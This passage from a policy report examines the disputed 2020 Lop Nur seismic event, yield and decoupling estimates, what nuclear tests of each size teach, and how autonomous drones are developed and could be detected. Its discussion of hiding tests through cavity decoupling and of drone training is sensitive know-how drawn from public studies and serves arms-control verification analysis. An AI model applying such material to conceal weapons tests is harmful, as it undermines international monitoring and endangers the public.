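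Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, had denied the accusation on 11 February, calling it "completely groundless".

### What the seismic record can support

The two locations are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi places them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Both locations are doubtful, which weakens what would otherwise be a serious objection to the American account. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the signal at only one station. With one station, seismologists can use the order in which the waves cross the instruments to estimate an event's direction, and the delay between P-waves and S-waves to estimate its distance. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction shifts the location by about 60 kilometres.

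The 12-second gap is also ambiguous. The cavity left by an underground explosion can collapse shortly afterwards and produce a second signal, but earthquakes can also come in pairs, as Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, favours the collapse explanation and places the event beneath the test site. A collapse would have happened in the same place as the explosion, so at least one of the CTBTO's locations would have to be wrong by 30 kilometres or more. An error that large is quite possible, but it would also mean that the public record cannot show that the event took place beneath the test site.

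NORSAR found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one station has good data, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Ford finds the accusation "highly credible", mainly because DiNanno and Yeaw spoke of China's preparations for tests, which they could not have learned from seismic data. He infers that they relied on secret intelligence, and he is well placed to know how such statements are prepared. But outsiders cannot check that intelligence, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any evidence beyond the public seismic readings. Osugi points out that nobody has reported radioactive material from the event.

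China probably has better data. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the network's records could settle the matter. SWP thinks the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation strengthens the American case. This is weak evidence, because a government may keep data about its nuclear test site secret even if it has nothing to hide.

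### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The magnitude formula can be rearranged to give the yield:

log10(Y) = (mb − a) / b

For magnitude 2.75 and the hard-rock constants, log₁₀ Y is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27, so the yield Y is 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes. If b is 1.0, the value for explosions at the same depth, the yield is 20 tonnes.

Published estimates are similar. NORSAR's is 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. Ford reports that Yeaw gave 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion tightly packed in hard rock, and said that about 5 tonnes of conventional explosive would produce the same signal. For an explosion in a cavity, these estimates have to be multiplied by the decoupling factor:

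| Yield if packed tightly in rock | Real yield with a factor of 20 | With a factor of 40 | With a factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 tonnes (b = 0.75) | 110 tonnes | 220 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes (Yeaw) | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 20 tonnes (b = 1.0) | 400 tonnes | 800 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

The same seismic record could therefore come from a few tonnes of explosive in rock or a nuclear explosion of several hundred tonnes in a cavity. On the lowest estimate, an explosion like Sterling's would have produced almost exactly this magnitude. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that a cavity could have hidden an explosion of hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton.

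None of this is evidence that there was a cavity. SWP multiplies Yeaw's 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tonnes "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, since legal experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. The argument is circular because the yield is that high only if China decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the United States is trying to prove.

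The numbers are also rough because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions, and an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The decoupling factor also depends on the rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the area as a salt lake and so well suited to decoupling, which would make the factor of 70 relevant. But according to Liang, China carried out its known underground tests there in granite and other rock, so a factor of 20 to 40 is more likely.

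### Satellite images and a second look at the data

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared a satellite image of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 with one from 25 June, three days after the alleged test. They found no significant change. This does not rule out a test, because China could have used another part of the site, or a tunnel test might have left nothing visible on the surface. The images would also not show any vehicles or equipment that arrived and left between those dates.

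They also searched earthquake catalogues and found nothing at Lop Nur that day. The US Geological Survey listed a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time and a depth of 10 kilometres. This is almost certainly the event in the CTBTO's catalogue at 10:38 UTC, with a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. Nobody claims that it was the test, but the two listings show that professional agencies can differ by more than 0.2 in magnitude and by 10 kilometres in depth, even for an event far stronger than the disputed one.

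Kitov searched the IMS data for weaker events using waveform cross-correlation. Standard software looks for a sudden rise in the energy of ground motion. Cross-correlation instead compares the incoming record with that of an earlier event, called the master event, and looks for the same pattern. Two events close together produce similar patterns at the same station, so the method can find a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. It can lower the detection threshold roughly tenfold.

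Kitov chose 76 master events in a wide area around Lop Nur and searched the records for 21 to 23 June. He covered three days because the news reports gave only a date, and he did not know the time zone. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 took place between 6:00 and 15:00, and he suspected that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

The reanalysis shows that small events are common in the region, so a weak signal on the date in question is not suspicious in itself. But the reanalysis does not identify the pair at 09:18, and no analyst has reviewed the 30 events. The search could also miss an explosion at a new place, because at distances of several hundred kilometres, the patterns match well only if the new event is within several kilometres of a master event.

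### What an inspection could have added

If the 1996 treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection. The treaty also encourages states to announce large chemical explosions in advance, and Osugi suggests that this might have prevented the suspicion. But the announcements cover only explosions of more than 300 tonnes, and a chemical explosion of about 5 tonnes could have produced this signal.

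An inspection would have been more useful, but inspectors would have needed to know where to look. The treaty limits an inspection to one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, and the CTBTO's two locations are too far apart for one inspection to cover both. Any xenon-133 would also have decayed long before the United States made its accusation, more than five years after the event. Inspectors arriving that late could still have searched for a cavity by measuring small changes in gravity or in how well the ground conducts electricity.

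### The Nevada experiments

The NNSA is setting off chemical explosions in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how decoupling changes the signals from an underground explosion. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, describe a plan to set off three charges of 13,580 kilograms of high explosive each: one packed tightly, one in a large chamber and one in a smaller chamber. Because the charges are the same, the researchers can attribute differences in the signals mainly to how each was placed.

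They carried out the tightly packed explosion on 18 October 2023, filling the space around the charge with sand. It was equivalent to 16.3 tonnes of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). That is close to the size of the Lop Nur event if that event was an explosion in solid rock. Seismometers at least 300 kilometres away recorded the Nevada explosion. The team had put canisters of tracer gas in the explosive, and sensors in the tunnel detected the gas over the following hours and days. One aim of the series is to find out whether gas and seismic data together can show what exploded and whether it was in a cavity.

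On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off another chemical explosion in the same tunnel. The agency did not say which of the planned explosions it was (NNSA, 2026), but the focus on decoupling matches the large-chamber explosion that Myers and colleagues had scheduled for that year. The agency will use the data to check its computer models and improve its detection software. It also said the United States had "determined" that China conducted a decoupled test in 2020.

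Better models might help analysts reinterpret the record from Kazakhstan, but they cannot supply data for stations that recorded nothing. The Nevada tunnel also runs through tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, so the results may not apply directly to granite or salt.

### The undefined zero-yield line

Even perfect instruments could not settle what legally counts as a nuclear explosion, because the 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all shared the "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez stress that there is no agreed definition and that it is technically difficult to distinguish a subcritical experiment from one that sustains a chain reaction. Both accounts can be true because the negotiators' understanding is not in the treaty's text. Ford reports that in 2019 the head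 of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said China and Russia had weakened a joint statement that would have confirmed a common understanding of zero yield.

The zero-yield line is far below anything the IMS can identify. An American subcritical experiment releases fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, according to SWP. A slightly different experiment could cross the line and release the equivalent of a few kilograms. The Soviet Union used steel vessels that could contain explosions of up to 50 kilograms, and the United States says that China uses explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur. A distant seismometer could not show whether an experiment in such a vessel was legal, but radiation detectors beside the vessel could, which is why Jill Hruby proposed them in 2023.

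Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the United States insists on testing, the major powers might permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under agreed monitoring. This would raise the legal limit to roughly the smallest yield the IMS can identify. But, like the 1974 treaty, it would require observers to measure yields. A decoupled explosion above the limit could look like one below it, so the plan would depend on instruments at the test sites.

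### How much verification is enough

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that technical facts alone cannot determine whether verification is adequate. Every monitoring system leaves some chance of undetected cheating. A government has to weigh that chance against the risks of having no agreement, and its judgment depends on what it believes about the other side's intentions and what cheating would gain. People who agree on what the instruments can detect may therefore still disagree about the treaty. Better instruments may not end the disagreement, because opponents can demand more certainty as detection improves.

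The responses to the Lop Nur accusation support her argument. Ford and SWP both take the accusation seriously. Ford concludes that the United States should carry out small nuclear tests of its own to avoid falling behind. SWP opposes this because China and Russia have more to learn from renewed testing. Their disagreement is about strategy, and a clearer seismic record would not resolve it.

A government may decide that a hidden 50-tonne test would not matter, but it cannot honestly say that the IMS would identify one. An opponent of the treaty also cannot reasonably claim that a state could count on hiding a 20-kiloton test in Asia, even in a cavity. In the 1980s, Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, considered verification effective if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Seismologists can estimate which violations monitoring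 would reveal, but whether a violation of a few hundred tonnes is militarily significant depends on what a weapons designer could learn from it.

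## When a control on testing holds back a weapon

A ban on testing holds back a weapon only if its developer needs the banned test. Reliance on testing is how much a developer needs a given kind of test before trusting a new weapon. The definition specifies the kind of test because one weapon may go through several. The US Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons all the time without exploding them (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). A missile builder relies on flight tests, whether or not the warhead ever explodes.

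### Designs that need a nuclear test and designs that do not

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the first of its design to explode. It was a gun-type bomb, which fired one piece of highly enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another. Together the two pieces held enough uranium for a runaway chain reaction. Engineers could fire the gun with a dummy projectile and study the uranium in a laboratory, which gave them enough confidence to use the weapon without a nuclear test.

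The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later was harder to build. In a gun, plutonium would start its chain reaction too early and blow itself apart before much of it had fissioned. The designers instead surrounded a plutonium core with explosives shaped to squeeze it evenly from all sides, a method called implosion. They were not sure it would work, so they exploded one device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. They needed only that one test before the bomb was dropped on Nagasaki 24 days later.

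The need for a test has shrunk since then, at least for simple bombs. The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that even a state with little industry and no history of nuclear testing could rely on an untested single-stage, unboosted bomb, provided it had enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction). An unboosted bomb works by fission alone. In a boosted bomb, a small amount of fusion fuel in the core releases extra neutrons, which split more of the uranium or plutonium. Boosting allows a much smaller and lighter weapon, but the fusion has to start in the instant before the core flies apart.

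Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, rely on testing most, because even a small shortfall in the fission primary can stop the fusion stage from igniting. The council judged that a newcomer could not be confident in a modern two-stage weapon without tests of several kilotons. Russia and China would also need several such tests to develop strategic weapons outside the range of designs they have already tested.

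A state may also test a bomb that it could have deployed without testing. The council thought inexperienced states were the most likely to decide that even one test of several kilotons was worth doing for the extra confidence. India and Pakistan built forces that matter militarily in their region after only a few tests, which they did not try to hide.

### What a test of each size teaches

The National Research Council also listed what states could learn from underground tests of different sizes. Each row of the table includes the gains from the rows above it, and an experienced state could make every gain that an inexperienced state could.

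| Yield | State with little test experience | Further gains for an experienced state | Can the tester hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining chain reaction | Data on materials under pressure; trials of explosives for implosion; a simple, bulky fission bomb | Limited insights into boosted designs | Legal under the 1996 treaty |
| Under 1 tonne | Practice with weapons physics experiments | One-point safety tests; checks on some unboosted designs and computer codes | Probably |
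| 1 to 100 tonnes | One-point safety tests; somewhat lighter or more efficient unboosted bombs | Checks on some unboosted bombs with yields well below a kiloton | Possibly, depending on the place |
| 100 tonnes to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs; confidence in certain small ones | Proof tests of compact weapons up to 1 kiloton; checks on some untested implosion designs | Less likely, and only with measures such as decoupling |
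| 1 to 10 kilotons | A start on low-yield boosted bombs; eventually some low-yield thermonuclear weapons | Full development of both | Unlikely |
| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually, boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New configurations of both; advanced strategic concepts | No |

A country thus learns the least from the tests that are easiest to hide, and it would need more detectable tests to develop weapons that would change the strategic balance. The United States says China was preparing at Lop Nur for tests of "hundreds of tons", which belong in the fourth row. Such tests could help China check its computer codes and prove a small battlefield weapon, but they could not establish that a new type of thermonuclear warhead works at full yield.

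The council warned that any such table risks oversimplifying, and its judgments have political critics. Its report updated the 2002 National Academies study, which had reached similar conclusions. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a witness who appeared before both panels recalls that the first panel's membership looked somewhat like "a stacked deck", because its chairman had led the president's campaign for the treaty. This is a fair reason for caution about how the panels weighed the risks. It casts less doubt on the link between a test's yield and what the tester can learn, since boosting and fusion cannot be studied at full scale in an explosion too small to produce them.

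During a testing moratorium between 1958 and 1961, American laboratories carried out 46 "hydronuclear" experiments, which produced a chain reaction but released very little nuclear energy. The laboratories put a reduced amount of fissile material into a nearly complete weapon and added more in small steps, to find out whether warheads already in production would be safe in an accident. The largest release was equivalent to less than 0.01 pounds of explosive. Soviet scientists carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990 and also used them to study how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure.

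The council could not identify any significant advantage a state would gain from tests below 1 tonne, although it accepted that they might help Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising its warheads. The directors of the American laboratories said they would rather spend the money on computer models and other experiments.

A state that needs several tests also has to escape detection several times. If each test has a probability p of going undetected, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of hiding n tests is:

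P = pⁿ

If each test has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection (p = 0.9), the chance that all of them escape is 81 per cent for two tests, 73 per cent for three and 53 per cent for six. The council estimated that a tester has to cut the yield by a factor of about three to raise p from 10 to 90 per cent. The tester then learns less from each explosion. The outcomes may not be fully independent, because a cavity that hid one explosion might well hide the next. But a tester developing a new design needs many measuring instruments at the site, which give intelligence agencies more to find.

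### Keeping warheads without explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Most took place in Nevada, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designed many of the weapons, still uses the results to assess today's warheads. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined the laboratory in the 1980s, calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut" in Gibson (2025), *Answers from underground*. Designers could find out whether a weapon worked by exploding it, even if they didn't understand every detail of how it worked.

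Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced test explosions, has to supply that understanding. Technicians take warheads apart to look for signs of ageing, and engineers refurbish or replace the parts. Physicists use supercomputers to calculate how the weapon would perform and check the calculations against laboratory experiments and the records of old tests.

Subcritical experiments provide some of the data. In PULSE, a laboratory about 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert, workers put plutonium and high explosive in a steel vessel. The explosive compresses the plutonium much as it would in a warhead's primary, but without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus records how the metal moves and whether it implodes evenly. Afterwards, workers seal the vessel in a tunnel, and physicists compare the measurements with computer predictions.

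The 34th American subcritical experiment, in May 2024, performed as predicted and collected data on more than 200 channels, according to NNSS, the Nevada site that hosts PULSE. Marvin Adams, then in charge of the NNSA's weapons programmes, said there was no technical need to return to underground nuclear explosions.

His confidence depends on what the National Research Council describes as an adequate ratio of margin to uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warhead's fusion stage needs at least 5 kilotons from the primary and the computer predicts 8. The margin is 3 kilotons. If the prediction could be wrong by 1 kiloton, the ratio is 3, and the warhead should work. If ageing lowers the prediction to 6.5 kilotons and the possible error grows to 1.5, the ratio falls to 1, and designers can no longer be sure it will work. They can replace the aged parts, which raises the margin,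 or do experiments that reduce the uncertainty, and neither necessarily requires a nuclear explosion.

### The American programme in 2026

Stewardship began as a way to keep old warheads working, but the American programme now also produces modified ones. In April 2026 the NNSA's head told Congress that the agency would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production (Williams, 2026). The agency had completed the first B61-13, a variant of an older bomb, in May 2025, almost a year early. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Budget Request* covers seven simultaneous warhead modernisation programmes and building the capacity to make 80 plutonium cores a year as close to 2030 as possible. It has no line item for testing nuclear weapons (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026).

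The Trump administration has also reversed Obama-era prohibitions on new warheads and capabilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by nuclear-news (*America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal*, 2026). A startup is building a fusion plant in Albuquerque that, by the end of the decade, would expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. In November the NNSA announced that the United States could again make a specialised weapons material that it had not produced for 20 years (*U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years*, 2026).

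The NNSA intends to carry out about three subcritical experiments a year by the end of the decade and is expanding PULSE to make this possible. In February 2026, Los Alamos certified a six-foot steel vessel for one of these experiments, according to the *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026) by federal safety inspectors at the DNFSB. The site also plans to add a second hoist to handle the faster pace (DNFSB, 2026).

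Two new machines will measure what Cygnus cannot. ZEUS will fire a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as it implodes and record the gamma rays that come out, which will show how close the metal came to a self-sustaining reaction. Scorpius, a 400-foot accelerator due in the early 2030s, will take four successive images of the last part of an implosion, a stage scientists still have questions about.

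Some of these experiments are for new designs. Gibson (2025) reports in *A critical crew* that Candace Joggerst, a Los Alamos physicist who designs primaries on a computer, was preparing to try out one of her designs in a subcritical experiment planned for early 2026. It was to be the first of five, with the other four to follow on ZEUS. Joggerst said there was no other way to push plutonium as a nuclear detonation would.

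### Has nuclear design become a simulated activity?

Much of the daily work of designing nuclear weapons no longer involves nuclear explosions. Designers use computer codes and check them with experiments that produce no signal a foreign seismometer could identify as a weapons test. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty permits both. If designers could do all their work this way, a ban on explosions would now restrain very little.

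But designers trust the codes because they have compared them with real nuclear explosions. The codes contain approximations, and old test records show how large the resulting errors are. Designers have good reason to expect errors of a similar size for a design between two tested ones. They have no comparable check for a design well outside the tested range, so they are unsure how large the error in its calculated margin could be. The National Research Council therefore expected that, under a test ban, states could deploy with confidence only designs within the range of those they had already tested.

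France planned for this limit before it stopped testing. According to its 2008 defence white paper, which the council quotes, France could not guarantee identical replacements for its ageing warheads without nuclear tests. It therefore based the new ones on a "robust warhead" concept, which needed no further tests because France had validated it in its final series of explosions.

Laboratory experiments cannot fully replace those records. AFCEA, an American defence electronics association, reported an experiment in which the lasers of the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.065 megajoules to a small target and produced 3.6 megajoules of fusion energy. The results help to assess whether warheads would survive enemy missile defences. But 3.6 megajoules is the energy of about 0.86 kilograms of TNT, less than a millionth of the energy of a 1-kiloton explosion. Subcritical experiments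 use realistic quantities of plutonium but stop before the chain reaction that would heat the fusion fuel. Only a full nuclear explosion shows a complete weapon's boosting and fusion stages working together.

Since the council wrote in 2012, better instruments may have widened the range of designs a laboratory would certify. Michael Furlanetto, who directs Los Alamos's work on such instruments, expects Scorpius to reveal more about plutonium in the relevant conditions than scientists have ever known. How far this would let designers depart from tested weapons is not public. Laboratories also need experienced people to judge the codes, and the congressional auditor GAO found that the NNSA had not fully assessed what the workforce and research for stewardship would cost.

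Past tests are so valuable that a ban constrains states less if they have already tested a lot. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) warned that renewed American testing would lead other countries to test and catch up in nuclear knowledge. The Stimson Center says China and North Korea have the most to gain from renewed testing because they have limited test data. The National Research Council noted that a state could also build a more advanced weapon without doing its own tests if it received a tested design from elsewhere, and no monitoring network would detect the transfer.

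### Five conditions for a remotely verified control

The nuclear record suggests five conditions that a control on testing has to meet if outsiders are to verify it from a distance:

1. The developer needs the test. Otherwise the developer can obey the ban and still build the weapon.
2. The test sends a signal to sensors outside the country. Otherwise verification depends on inspectors or informants.
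3. Observers can tell the signal from innocent events. Otherwise a violator can blame an earthquake or a mine, and an innocent state cannot clear itself.
4. Tests too small to be caught bring little military gain. Otherwise a state can develop the weapon below the detection limit.
5. Detection comes early enough for other states to respond before the weapon changes the military balance.

The table applies these conditions to the two test ban treaties and to a simple fission bomb that a state builds without testing. For the 1996 treaty, the weapon is a new type of thermonuclear warhead, which is the kind of weapon the treaty restrains most.

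| Condition | 1963 treaty | 1996 treaty | Untested first-generation bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer needs the test | No, because underground tests could replace the banned ones | Yes | No |
| Signal reaches outside sensors | Yes | Yes | No test, so no signal |
| Observers can identify it | Usually | Yes at several kilotons; often not below about 500 tonnes | Nothing to identify |
| Undetected tests bring little gain | Yes | Mostly, though experienced states gain something | No, since the state gets the bomb with no test at all |
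| Detection comes in time | Yes | Probably, if development takes several tests | No |

The 1963 treaty shows how much the developer's need matters. It largely met the other four conditions, but even an undetected test in the air would have taught a state little that it could not learn legally underground. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development.

The 1996 treaty closed that gap. Its weakest point is that a state with a long test record could gain from undetected tests, using explosions of a few hundred tonnes to check its codes or prove a compact weapon. Whether this gain is "little" depends on how much a government fears a rival's small battlefield weapons. The council thought the United States could respond to such weapons without testing again, but Christopher Ford favours small American tests.

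How much time other states have to respond after detecting a test also depends on the weapon. The United States detected the first Soviet test within five days, but by then the Soviet Union already had a working design. Detecting the first test of a new thermonuclear warhead would leave more time, because the developer would probably need several more explosions before deploying it. Early detection only gives other states a chance to act. North Korea kept its weapons even though stations around the world recorded all six of its tests.

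A control on testing does not hold back a first-generation bomb, so other states have to control its ingredients. The council considered the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium at least as great a barrier to new nuclear states as a test ban. The factories that make these materials are large and specialised, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 inspectors can check many of them long before anyone has a bomb to test.

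## How AI-enabled weapons are developed and what each stage reveals

Many AI-enabled weapons need nothing as scarce as enriched uranium or plutonium. A small drone that finds and strikes vehicles needs a camera and an onboard computer, which civilian firms sell, and an explosive charge and thousands of pictures of vehicles, which most armies already have. Other states therefore have little chance of controlling these items and would have to detect the development itself.

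### From pictures to combat

Development starts with collecting video of vehicles from the heights and angles at which the drone will film them, in different weather, and with some of the vehicles half hidden under trees or netting. Engineers can film their own army's vehicles or use old surveillance footage. People then mark and label the vehicles in each picture. A first collection may take weeks or months, and the work continues for as long as the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. An outsider might see a drone circling over parked tanks, but armies fly drones over tanks for many other reasons.

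The drone's software has two trained parts. One network learns from the labelled pictures to recognise vehicles. The other learns to fly, often through reinforcement learning, in which a simulated drone tries actions and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Networks of this size train in minutes to days on equipment that fits in an office. Only the largest general-purpose models need data centres big enough to attract a foreign observer's attention.

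Engineers then test the trained software in simulation. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, set out a sequence of tests for spacecraft that suits drones just as well. It begins with simple simulators, in which thousands of randomised runs expose bad behaviour at little expense. The software then moves to more detailed simulators, which engineers have checked against data from the real vehicle.

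The next tests take place indoors on a bench. In processor-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the actual flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and calculates how the aircraft would respond. This shows whether the software is fast enough. If it takes 40 milliseconds to recognise a vehicle, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves 1.1 metres in that time. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real sensors and motors.

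In shadow mode, a human flies the drone while the new software runs on board without controlling anything. The software records which vehicles it would have attacked, and engineers compare its choices with the pilot's and with what was on the ground. Any training or reconnaissance flight can double as such a test. Shadow mode is less useful for checking how the software steers, because its decisions never move the aircraft, so engineers can't see where a bad one would have led. For the same reason, Hobbs and colleagues criticise traditional spacecraft tests that rely on pre-recorded data. To an outsider, a shadow-mode flight looks like an ordinary piloted flight, including the pilot's radio link.

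Eventually the drone has to fly by itself outdoors and hit a target. A field trial needs open ground, clear airspace, target vehicles and, at some point, live charges. Satellites can photograph the range and the wrecked targets, but even seeing a drone hit a truck does not establish whether a person or the drone's software chose it.

Once the drone is in service, other states can learn about it from deliveries, wreckage and attacks, but an army that first identifies it at this stage is already facing it. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

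The times in the table are rough estimates for a small attack drone. A combat aircraft would need longer at every physical stage.

| Stage | What developers do | Where | Rough time | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Film vehicles and label the pictures | Bases, ranges, the front, offices | Weeks to months, then continuously | Camera flights that look like reconnaissance or training |
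| Training | Adjust the networks using pictures and simulation | A workstation or rented servers | Minutes to days | Nothing |
| Simulated trials | Run thousands of virtual missions | The same computers | Hours to weeks | Nothing |
| Bench tests | Connect the software to the real processor, sensors and motors | A laboratory | Days to weeks | Nothing without access to the building |
| Shadow mode | Compare the software's choices with a pilot's | Wherever pilots already fly | Weeks to months | An ordinary piloted flight |
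| Field trials | Let the drone find and strike targets | A range or a war zone | Days to months | Aircraft, targets, explosions, radio traffic |
| Fielding | Build the drones and issue them to units | Factories, depots, units | Months | Deliveries, wreckage, attacks |
| Software updates | Load a new version | Anywhere with a laptop or data link | Minutes | Nothing, unless the drone's behaviour changes noticeably |

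The field trial is the most visible stage of development. Whether a developer can skip it or make it very small depends mainly on how well simulation predicts the real machine's behavior.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

Software that flies perfectly in a simulator often flies badly on a real drone, a loss of performance called the simulation-to-reality gap. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) attributes the gap mainly to two differences. First, a real drone does not move exactly as the simulated one does. For example, as its battery drains, the motors produce less power for the same command. Second, a real drone estimates its position less accurately, because fast flight blurs the camera image and the errors add up.

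Developers can narrow the gap by changing the drone's weight, the wind, the light and the sensor noise from one simulated run to the next, so that the software has to learn behaviour that works in all of them. If the range of variations is wide enough, real conditions should fall within it. But software trained this way may fly more cautiously than it needs to in any given conditions.

Another way is to fit the simulator to real flight data. Developers fly the drone, record how it accelerated and compare this with what the simulator predicted. The difference is called the residual. They then add it to the simulator:

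corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + residual

The residual depends on what the drone is doing, so developers need a model that can estimate it for situations they did not record. They correct the simulator with that model, then train the software further in it. Developers can also combine the two methods.

### The Swift racing drone

Kaufmann's team, from the University of Zurich and Intel, used fitted flight data to build Swift, a small four-rotor drone that races by itself. It uses only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. One network finds the corners of the racing gates in the camera image. Swift combines the corner positions with its motion readings and a map of the track to estimate where it is. Another network converts this estimate, 100 times a second, into commands for thrust and rotation.

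The second network learned to fly entirely in simulation. At each step, it received a score:

r = r_prog + r_perc + r_cmd − r_crash

The first term rewards progress towards the next gate, the second rewards keeping that gate in the camera's view, and the third encourages smooth commands. The last penalizes hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area. The network learned a good racing line through training to increase its score, without being shown an example.

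Training took 100 million steps and 50 minutes on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. If each step represents a hundredth of a second, matching Swift's rate in flight, the training covered about 278 hours of flying.

The researchers then made three flights on the real track, lasting about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system in the building measured the drone's true position. The errors in the drone's movement were mostly repeatable, so their model predicted each one from the errors measured at the five most similar recorded moments. The errors in Swift's estimate of its own position were more random, so the researchers used a statistical model that generated many plausible patterns of drift. They added both models to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

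The 50-second figure leaves out some of the real flying. The team had also used flight data from the track to model air resistance, and Swift flew 483 recorded laps during the week of practice and racing, which comes to about 45 minutes at roughly 5.5 seconds a lap. The real flying was still tiny compared with the simulated experience.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the same track. The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and each race lasted three laps.

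| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, at 17.465 seconds against Vanover's best of 17.956. Its 15 wins in 25 races show that it could compete with champions, but not that it was clearly better, because a racer with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 about one time in five.

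Swift's ten defeats are more informative about weapons. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent's position and always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it had a safe lead. It had also never learned to recover from a crash, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, drone researcher Guido de Croon wrote in a commentary that Swift would also have to cope with wind and less clearly marked gates to race anywhere.

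Some of this changed quickly. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology, where de Croon works, won a competition in Abu Dhabi with an autonomous drone that had a single camera and beat human champions. The course was built by the organisers rather than the researchers. A battlefield is still much less predictable than a race track, and it has opponents who try to fool the camera.

Swift's races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, and the paper appeared in August 2023. The hangar's roof would have hidden the races from any satellite passing overhead.

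### Dogfights in the X-62A

Larger aircraft are harder to hide. In the best-known example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to have software fly a fighter in close combat under its Air Combat Evolution programme. In August 2020, programs from eight teams fought each other in a simulator. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

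The contest favoured the software. It received the other aircraft's exact position at all times, which no real sensor could have provided, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid human pilots to practise. A simulated crash had no real consequences. The result showed that software could learn to manoeuvre in a dogfight, but gave little evidence of how it would perform in the air.

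DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that test software can fly it. AI first flew the aircraft in December 2022 from Edwards Air Force Base in California, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Between then and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Test programs normally make few changes to such software, and make them slowly, because an error can destroy the aircraft.

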